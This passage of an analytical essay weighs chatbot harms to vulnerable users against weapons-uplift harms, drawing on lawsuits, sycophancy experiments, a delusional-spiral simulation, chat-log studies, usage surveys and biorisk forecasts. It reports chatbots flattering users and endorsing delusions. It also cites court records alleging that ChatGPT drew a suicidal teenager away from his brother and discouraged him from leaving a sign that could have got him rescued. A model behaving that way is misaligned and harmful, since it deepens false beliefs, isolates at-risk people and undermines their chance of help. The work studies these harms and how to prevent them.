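Her complaint presents Ikner both as someone who misused ChatGPT and as a vulnerable user. According to Orlando Weekly, it calls ChatGPT his "co-conspirator", but also alleges that he was plainly showing "paranoia, delusion, fixation" and that the chatbot fed his delusions. Florida Phoenix reporters reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT and found material that could support either description. He asked practical questions about weapons and the campus, and the night before the shooting he wrote that he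 believed God had given up on him. Futurism's *Warning Signs* adds that he had confided in the chatbot about his loneliness.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources, and that it did not encourage harm. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) likewise argues that the answers were neutral and the questions not obviously murderous. If so, ChatGPT gave the user little or no uplift. But months of other conversation could still have made an attack seem more reasonable to him. A chatbot can make someone more willing to kill without making him more able to, or the reverse. In the Soelberg case, for instance, the families allege only that the chatbot made him more willing.

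Some suits also claim that the company knew of the danger and did not report it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 allege that OpenAI knew the suspect was planning an attack and chose not to warn the authorities. This allegation does not depend on whether the chatbot changed the suspect's abilities or state of mind. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida case, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

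The people who died in Florida were not hurt through their own conversations with a chatbot, so their deaths are not vulnerable-user harms, even if the gunman was a vulnerable user. The EU's wording is wider and includes harm to "another person". The narrower definition excludes bystanders whom a safeguard for vulnerable users might also save, so anyone adding up the safeguard's benefits has to remember to include them. Without the narrower definition, misuse by any attacker with a troubled mind would be classed as a vulnerable-user harm.

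### Adults who choose for themselves

Unlike bystanders, adult users arguably agreed to the risk, and many people think that this should settle the question. Adults also take risks when they drink, climb mountains or stay in bad relationships. Some users want a chatbot for company and know what it is. Others want to talk about suicidal thoughts without someone taking over, and may not be able to afford a therapist. Protecting these people against their wishes treats them as incapable, a complaint that people with psychiatric diagnoses have long made about medicine. One Reddit user in Noshin and Sultana's collection reported that ChatGPT repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line while the user was arguing with it about its factual mistakes.

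A conversation can damage a person's ability to choose. Rogers and colleagues favour relational theories of autonomy, according to which people develop and keep the capacity to run their own lives through their relationships, and can lose some of it through exploitative ones. Suppose a man decides in January to discuss physics with a chatbot, and by May he believes that he has a cosmic mission and that his wife is an obstacle to it. His choice in January doesn't count as consent to what he does in May. On this view, protecting users helps preserve their autonomy, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* presents both EU bans as attempts to preserve people's ability to decide for themselves.

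This reply can apply too broadly, because good teachers, novels and religious conversions also change people's minds. It needs a limit, such as whether the person can still weigh evidence against the new belief and stop the conversations. Even with a limit there will be mistakes, since the clinicians in the King's College London study often disagreed at first about who was deluded.

How much those mistakes matter depends on how the developer responds. Rogers and colleagues prefer responses that restore people's agency and involve them wherever possible. If a user believes the neighbours are spies, a chatbot that declines to agree leaves the user free to go on believing it, whereas locking the account or calling the police takes a decision away from the user. Autonomy is therefore a serious objection to lockouts and alerts, but a weak objection to a chatbot that stops flattering people.

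### A working definition

A user is vulnerable to a particular serious harm at a given point in their conversations if they are much more likely than most users to suffer it through the chatbot's replies, or much less able to recognise and resist it. This may be because of something about the person, their circumstances or the conversations themselves.

Nobody yet has the data to put a number on "much". The 17-year-old is not vulnerable while doing algebra, though age is still a good reason for cautious defaults. The adult with no psychiatric history becomes vulnerable partway through, so a check made only at sign-up would miss this.

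## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Some users count as vulnerable because of the conversations themselves, which assumes that a conversation can do serious damage. Companies and families disagree about whether it did in particular cases, and they often argue past each other because "caused" can mean at least three things:

- The harm would not have happened without the chatbot.
- The chatbot made the harm more likely.
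- The chatbot could have prevented the harm and didn't.

Suppose a woman who has decided to end her life tells a chatbot so. It replies with sympathy and a helpline number, and she dies that night. If she would have died without talking to the chatbot, it neither caused her death in the first sense nor made it more likely. But if it could have saved her by messaging her sister, it failed to prevent her death. We wouldn't blame the maker of a diary for failing to alert anyone to what she wrote in it, so whether we should blame the chatbot's company depends on what we think chatbots ought to do.

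Making a death more likely also differs from being necessary for it. Imagine 1,000 people in similar distress, of whom 20 would die without a chatbot and 30 die with one. If the chatbot saves nobody, the share of the 30 deaths that would not have happened without it is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.03 - 0.02}{0.03} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where $p_1$ is the risk with the chatbot and $p_0$ the risk without it. Ten people died because of the chatbot, but nobody can say which ten, and any one of the 30 would probably have died anyway.

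This matters in court because a defendant in a California negligence case must have been a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that this test normally excludes harm that would have happened anyway. All 30 families could therefore lose. A developer deciding where to put its safeguards doesn't need to identify the victims, because preventing ten deaths is worthwhile either way.

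"Without the chatbot" is also ambiguous. The alternative might be no chatbot, an internet forum, a patient friend, or the same chatbot with better safeguards. The last alternative is the most useful comparison for setting priorities, but almost no study makes it directly.

### People who were already in distress

Lonely, sleepless and frightened people have more reason than others to talk to a chatbot. In the King's College London reports, companionship was the most common reason for use, at 20%, and emotional support accounted for another 18%. If people in distress use chatbots more, heavy users will have worse mental health than light users even if chatbots have no effect on their mental health.

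Heavy chatbot use before a mental health crisis doesn't always show that the chatbot caused it. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a lot, so a sudden jump in messages may be an early symptom. People also have delusions about whatever technology is around them. Psychiatrists saw patients with delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, but few concluded that television caused psychosis.

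OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on the difficulty of showing that the chatbot caused the harm. The company says that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argues that he broke its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

These points respond to different claims. The terms of use have no bearing on causation. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they don't show that ChatGPT left his risk unchanged, since a person already at risk may be the easiest to push further. The directions to seek help are evidence against the claim that ChatGPT failed to prevent his death, though they would be stronger evidence if nothing else in the conversations undermined them.

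The family's lawyers reject the whole defence. In Metz's *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death by suicide*, Jay Edelson said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Raine talked to and gave him "a last pep talk".

Using a chatbot shortly before dying is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death, because people often do ordinary things shortly before they die. A more serious allegation, according to court records that PolitiFact describes, is that Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where somebody would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT advised him against it. If the full transcripts confirm this, his years of earlier suicidal thoughts do not rebut the allegation, because ChatGPT discouraged him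 from a step that he hoped would get him rescued.

More evidence may come out. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's. This was partly to deal with shared discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

### How a conversation could do damage

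The best-known proposed mechanism is a loop of agreement. A user mentions a vague suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as plausible and perhaps adds a supporting detail. The user grows more confident and states the idea more strongly, and the chatbot's next reply starts from the stronger version. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people in close contact come to share.

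Another loop can form even if the user says nothing new. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier messages. Once it has written that the user has discovered a new law of physics, the consistent continuation is to treat the discovery as real.

A chatbot may also distance a user from people who would object. Raine wrote in March 2025 that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. According to court records quoted by PolitiFact, ChatGPT replied that Raine's brother had met only the version of him that Raine let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". A person who believes this has less reason to talk to his brother, who might offer a different view.

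The proposed ways a chatbot could contribute to suicide are simpler. It may give dangerous information, make death seem reasonable, or discourage the person from telling anyone. Researchers can't ethically test these effects in an experiment, so most of the experimental evidence concerns milder effects of chatbot flattery.

### Experiments on flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being in a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people talked with a live chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing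 they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

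The researchers assigned the replies at random, so selection can't explain the results. This is good evidence that flattery changes what people think of their own behaviour, and the effect wasn't confined to a narrow group. But the comparison chatbot told people they were wrong, and this criticism may account for some of the gap by making people more apologetic than they would have been with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

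The "dependence" in the title is also milder than it sounds. Participants who got flattery rated the replies as 9% to 15% better and themselves as about 13% more likely to return with similar questions, but the experiments didn't measure whether they did return. The experiments were also deliberately limited to low-risk outcomes, such as not apologising to a flatmate, which is far less serious than losing touch with reality.

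### A model of the spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study dangerous delusions. The simulated user is a perfect reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose she is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and they are. She starts at 50%. In each round she voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two news items, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of supporting the false view, and reports one. She assumes that it picked an item at random and reported it honestly, so each item multiplies her odds by

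$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

in whichever direction it points.

A fully sycophantic chatbot reports whatever evidence supports the view she just voiced, and invents it if necessary. If she happens to voice the worry first, her confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises to 60%. She is then more likely than not to voice the worry again, and if she does, her confidence rises to 69%. After $n$ more confirmations than contradictions, the odds she gives that vaccines are dangerous are $1.5^n$ to 1.

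| Net confirmations of the false view | Her confidence in it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count 99% confidence as a catastrophic spiral, so 12 net confirmations are enough to produce one. The chatbot does not aim to mislead the user. If she had first expressed trust in vaccines, the same process would probably have led her to the truth.

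The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts regardless of the user's opinion did less damage than one that invented facts to support it.

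The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that can't lie but can still choose which true item to report. This helped only partly, because the chatbot can still mislead the user by choosing items that support the false view. When it has two items to choose from, the chance that at least one supports the false view is $1 - (3/5)^2 = 64\%$, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such an item only 40% of the time.

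The second remedy was to make the user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how sycophantic it is. Her risk was far lower, and it fell again at high levels of sycophancy because constant agreement is easy to notice. It remained above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic.

The paper's title overstates the danger to perfect reasoners. The users who spiral in large numbers reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Probability theory implies that a user who starts at even odds and has a correct picture of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small rates matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

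The model also leaves out two important things. The first is any source of information besides the chatbot, such as a husband, doctor or newspaper. This makes spirals easier but may be realistic for someone very isolated. The second is the persistence of clinical delusions despite contrary evidence. The simulated user would change her mind if she saw such evidence, so the simulation explains how a sane person could become confident of something false, but not why some people then can't give up the belief.

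### Nineteen people's chat logs

Mehta and colleagues looked for these loops in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated logs containing 390,447 messages. Many of these donors came through the same support group that supplied the King's College London reports. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

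The researchers then estimated how strongly earlier messages predicted later ones. For a user's message, their model is roughly

$$\text{log-odds of delusion} = \alpha + \beta_{1} z_{\text{chatbot}} + \beta_{2} z_{\text{user}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the person's baseline, and each $z$ is a running total that jumps when the chatbot or the user endorses a delusion, after which the total fades. The $\beta$ terms are the weights on these totals. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

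Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, and half of it was gone in about half a turn. Chatbots had a weaker effect on users that lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence on average was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This supports the consistency loop over the more popular explanation that chatbots echo the user. It also suggests that helping a chatbot recover from its own bad messages may matter as much as making those messages rare.

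The model fitted the data much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. They take this as evidence against the view that the delusions would have developed in the same way without the chatbot. It is some evidence, but the chatbot's replies may help predict a user's delusions without causing them, because the replies may reflect how deluded the user already is.

Errors in the labels make this worry more serious. About a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. If the label misses something about a user's message that shows up in the chatbot's reply, the reply will help predict the user's next message even if the user ignores the reply.

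Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run an experiment, because they consider it unethical to provoke delusions. They also didn't study what happened when chatbots disagreed with users. This is a significant gap because flatly contradicting a delusion often fails in therapy, so a less agreeable chatbot might have prevented less harm than one would expect.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) feeds real conversation histories to other models and records their replies. This shows what a different chatbot would have written, but not what the person would have done next.

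### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by about 6 points among the depressed participants who used Therabot and by less than 3 among those on the waiting list.

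That is a large effect, though a waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing. The researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues written for therapy, and staff monitored its messages. The result shows that a language model can help people with mental illness, but it provides little evidence about the effects of an unsupervised general-purpose assistant.

Companionship may help too. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. These effects were short-term, and clinicians worry about what happens after months of use.

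Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

We should treat these accounts as we treat the families' complaints. The students can't know what they would have done without Replika, and a survey of current users can't include anyone who died. But we can't consistently believe a mother who says a chatbot caused her son's death and dismiss a student who says one saved her life.

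Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories are not clinical delusions, but the result suggests that much of the danger comes from how developers set chatbots up to respond.

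If chatbots save some people and endanger others, the change in total deaths can hide both effects. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 people would die without a chatbot and 30 with one. If the chatbot saves 5 of those 20, the other 15 die anyway, so it causes the remaining 15 of the 30 deaths. That is half of them, compared with a third if it saves no one. A chatbot that saved as many people as it killed wouldn't change the death rate, but a safeguard could still prevent the deaths it caused, as long as the safeguard didn't also remove whatever helped the others.

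### Studies that could settle it

Longer studies of ordinary use only partly avoid the selection problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result is only a correlation.

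Health records don't depend on people volunteering their stories. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often for delusions. They also found patients who had used chatbots constructively. The count of 38 is probably too low, because doctors record chatbot use only if it comes up, but it may also include people who would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

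A better study would be prospective, as Morrin and colleagues recommend. Clinics could ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis the same questions about chatbot use, including dates, and ask similar people without psychosis too. Better still, researchers could enrol people before anything goes wrong and measure their sleep, loneliness and symptoms as their chatbot use changes. This would show whether heavy use usually comes before the symptoms or after them. It would not rule out a third cause of both, such as a divorce.

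Model updates offer a way around that. If an update makes one company's chatbot more sycophantic, its users' lives don't all change on the same day. Researchers could compare the change in new episodes among those users with the change among users of other chatbots over the same period:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

where $A$ is the rate for the updated chatbot and $B$ the rate for the others. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks like a natural candidate, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, while delusions often take months to develop, and ChatGPT's expanded memory arrived in the same month. An update that stayed in place for longer, with no other major change, would make a better test.

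The most convincing study would be a randomised trial in which a developer gives half the participants a promising new safeguard. This would be ethical, unlike giving people a chatbot designed to make them deluded. It would also compare a chatbot with a safer version of itself, which is the comparison that matters for setting priorities.

The obstacle to a trial is the number of people it would need. Suppose a serious outcome affects 2 in 10,000 users a year and a safeguard would halve that. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. No university could recruit so many, but the largest chatbot companies have hundreds of millions of users. The companies would still need consent to link accounts to health records, because they can't tell from chat logs who ended up in hospital.

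## How large the expected harm is

Without a trial like that, an estimate has to combine a count of exposed people with a guess about how chatbots change their risk. The count is fairly reliable, but the guess is poor enough that the estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The estimate is still useful because it shows which assumptions determine whether vulnerable-user harm or uplift harm looks larger.

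### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the most useful exposure figures. It estimates how many weekly ChatGPT users show signs of three problems. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI's later announcement, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, puts the number above 1 billion.

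| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million | People, at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the shares from October 2025 still hold, which is doubtful because the models and the users have changed since then. The rows also can't be added together because, as OpenAI notes, some users show signs of more than one problem. At 800 million users, the combined total could be from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to nearly 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

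The table doesn't show whether ChatGPT harmed or helped these people. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die may have made the plan long before, and the reply may help. OpenAI estimated that an update cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide by 65%, but it didn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after, so outsiders can't work out how many people received a bad reply.

The figures also don't count people who hide their distress, or people like the woman in Seattle, whose danger came from an ordinary question about medication. They cover only one week. Many more people must pass through each group over a year, though far fewer than 52 times as many, since some stay in it for months.

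Then there are false alarms. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag

$$0.8 \times 0.05\% + 0.03\% \approx 0.07\%$$

of users, which matches the published figure, yet about 43% of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't give its real error rates, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

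### Surveys of children and young people

Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for company or comfort vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. The lowest figure is from the Pew Research Center, which found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

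The highest figure comes from the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group that surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). That category is very broad. It could include a 15-year-old who told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, though few people would call that using a chatbot as a companion.

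More detail is available in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 by a group that campaigns for children's safety online. It found that 86% used AI, that 37% of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and that a quarter of this last group sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. Multiplying these shares gives

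$$0.86 \times 0.37 \times 0.25 \approx 0.08$$

or about 8% of all the children. Among those who had used chatbots, 17% had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion. Parents' reports are therefore likely to miss most such incidents.

Many users are also younger than 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children, found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. The same survey gives some reason to doubt that most children are attached to chatbots, since only 11% of teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it a lot, and only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without.

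OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) likewise stresses practical use, reporting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. But in some of the documented cases, teenagers used a chatbot for schoolwork and also confided in it, so a high rate of practical use doesn't mean that few teenagers confide in chatbots.

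Adults use chatbots this way too. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI.

Several of the youth surveys link this kind of use to worse wellbeing. In Common Sense Media's data, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. All the researchers caution that the distress may have come first. The surveys therefore give a rough estimate of how many young people are exposed, but very little evidence of how the exposure affects them.

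### A rough estimate for suicide

Suppose that ChatGPT's weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, a round figure close to the world average. Then the number of suicides among them each year would be

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000$$

even if chatbots had no effect whatever. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 720 fewer. With 1 billion users, the baseline would be 90,000 deaths and a 1% change would be 900.

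The calculation wrongly assumes that the weekly users are a fixed group for a whole year and a cross-section of humanity. Few of them are small children, who almost never die by suicide, and lonely or distressed people may be overrepresented. Both would raise the baseline suicide rate. At 14 per 100,000, for example, a 1% change would be 1,120 deaths. The calculation also leaves out other companies' chatbots, deaths such as Suzanne Adams's, and all harms that people survive, including psychosis, divorce and lost jobs.

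The 1% is the weakest assumption, since it could as easily have been 0.1% or 5%. It isn't even clear whether chatbots increase or reduce deaths overall, because there is evidence that they help some people and doubt about whether they caused the deaths in the lawsuits. If all 720 extra deaths were among the 1.2 million people who show explicit suicidal signs in a given week, there would be one extra death for every 1,700 of them. That rate isn't absurd for a group in such danger, but this doesn't show that the 1% is right.

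National statistics won't easily settle the question. In a country with 60 million users, we would expect about 5,400 suicides a year among them, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 73 (the square root of 5,400). A 1% effect would be 54 deaths, too small to distinguish from that variation even if nothing else changed from one year to the next.

Even if ChatGPT's net effect on deaths were zero, a safeguard could still prevent the deaths it would otherwise cause. The number of those deaths matters more for setting priorities than the net effect does, and it is even harder to measure.

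### A rough estimate for biological attacks

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published an expert forecast of uplift harm in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how various AI capabilities would change that probability (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

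The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. If AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the figure rose to 1.5%. The added probability is 1.2 percentage points, so counting only the minimum toll gives

$$(0.015 - 0.003) \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200$$

extra expected deaths a year. That is already more than 720. But 100,000 was the threshold in the question, and an epidemic that passed it could kill far more people. What we need is the average toll of the epidemics that pass it, which the forecast doesn't supply.

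*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. It considers a scenario in which AI enables many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The average is 12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points. With the same average, the forecast by Williams and colleagues would give about 17,000 extra expected deaths a year instead of 1,200.

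The average depends on how quickly larger epidemics become rarer. Let $L$ be the threshold of 100,000 deaths and $M$ the worst possible toll, and suppose that an epidemic which passes $L$ has a probability of $(L/x)^a$ of also passing some higher toll $x$. The average toll is then

$$\bar{s} = L + \int_L^M \left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{a} dx$$

With $a = 1$, epidemics that pass a toll ten times higher are ten times rarer. With $a = 0.5$, they are only about three times rarer. Multiplying each average by 1.2% gives these results:

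| Worst possible toll | Extra expected deaths a year, if ten times rarer | Extra expected deaths a year, if about three times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| 10 million | 6,700 | 23,000 |
| 100 million | 9,500 | 75,000 |
| 1 billion | 12,000 | 240,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 15,000 | 680,000 |

The worst case, in which everybody dies, makes only a moderate difference in the middle column but accounts for about half of the 680,000 in the right-hand column. Its probability is roughly 1 in 24,000 a year, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events that rare.

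Asking forecasters about several tolls can reveal what they believe about the tail, the rare outcomes with the highest tolls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives an extreme example. Someone who assigns 5% to a pandemic by 2100 and 5% to human extinction from a pandemic by 2100 must believe that any pandemic in that period would kill everyone. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, both the experts and the generalists considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. This ranking is a modest reason to distrust the right-hand column, though the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT.

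### How much confidence each number deserves

The suicide estimate combines a well-known number of users with an invented effect. The biological estimate uses experts' considered opinions about something that hasn't happened, and they have already been wrong about part of it. Most expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model could do so by April 2025.

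This could mean that the higher risk of 1.5% a year arrived years early. It could also mean that the experts imagined a much more capable and widely useful AI than the one that passed the test, in which case 1.5% is too high for a model that does well on the test and little else. A few years without such an epidemic wouldn't settle the question, because even at 1.5% a year, the chance of getting through five years without one is about 93%.

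The forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot. A world in which AI matches top virologists probably differs in other ways, such as better laboratory automation, and the experts may have included those differences in their answers.

A simple way to allow for doubt is to multiply an estimate by the probability that it is right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI adds nothing to the risk of an epidemic and a 10% chance that the figure of 17,000 is correct. The expected toll is then 1,700, which is still more than twice 720. The same calculation with the minimum toll gives only 120. The 720 should also be discounted, because the effect it assumes may be zero or beneficial.

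We can avoid assuming an effect on suicide by calculating how large it would have to be. ChatGPT would have to raise its users' suicide rate by about 1.7% to match 1,200 expected deaths, and by about 24% to match 17,000. A 24% increase would mean roughly 1,300 extra deaths a year in the country with 60 million users. That is far outside the range of chance, and statisticians would probably have noticed it unless some other change was hiding it. We can therefore be fairly sure that the effect on suicide is not enormous, but no amount of ordinary data can rule out an epidemic of that scale.

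### Many separate deaths and one disaster

Both estimates weight every death equally, whether it happens alone or alongside a million others. Some people count a disaster as worse than the same number of scattered deaths, because it can also overwhelm hospitals, wreck economies and kill the people who would have helped the survivors. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

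We can include such a view by raising each toll to a power $g$ before multiplying by its probability:

$$\sum_i p_i \, s_i^{\,g}$$

With $g = 1$ this is ordinary expected harm. With $g = 1.2$, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as much as a million separate deaths, so the extra 1.2% risk counts as 12,000 deaths instead of 1,200. With $g = 0.8$, it counts as only 120. The 720 suicides count as 720 whatever the value of $g$, because each is a separate event with one death. A small change in moral outlook, here 0.2 in $g$, can therefore change the epidemic figure as much as a tenfold change in the forecast.

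I know of no good argument for a $g$ below 1, though such a value may describe how people react to large numbers. The better argument for giving scattered deaths extra weight is that the risk is concentrated on fewer people. If 720 deaths a year fall on 1.2 million people, each of them faces an added risk of 6 in 10,000. That is 4,000 times the added risk each person faces if an expected 1,200 deaths are spread over everyone on Earth, which is about 1.5 in 10 million. On some moral views, the people with the most at stake individually have the first claim on our help, even when helping others would save more lives in total.

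A law can set how much scattered deaths count relative to disasters without anyone having argued for that weighting. SB 53's single-incident threshold gives scattered deaths no weight, however many there are. That is much harder to defend than a $g$ of 1.2, since even people who think disasters are especially bad usually think 720 separate deaths matter.

### The case for putting uplift first

If ChatGPT had caused every suicide among its 800 million users, the toll would be 72,000 a year, and the true figure must be a small fraction of that. A single engineered epidemic could kill many times more than 72,000 people. Even without assuming any risk of human extinction, an average epidemic toll of 1.4 million is enough to put the epidemic risk far ahead of a 1% effect on suicide, after a steep discount for uncertainty.

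The total expected harm from uplift would be higher if it included chemical weapons or attacks on infrastructure as well as biology. Defenders of the two-way division also point out that an attack may be the first proof that a weapons safeguard has failed.

### The case for putting vulnerable users first

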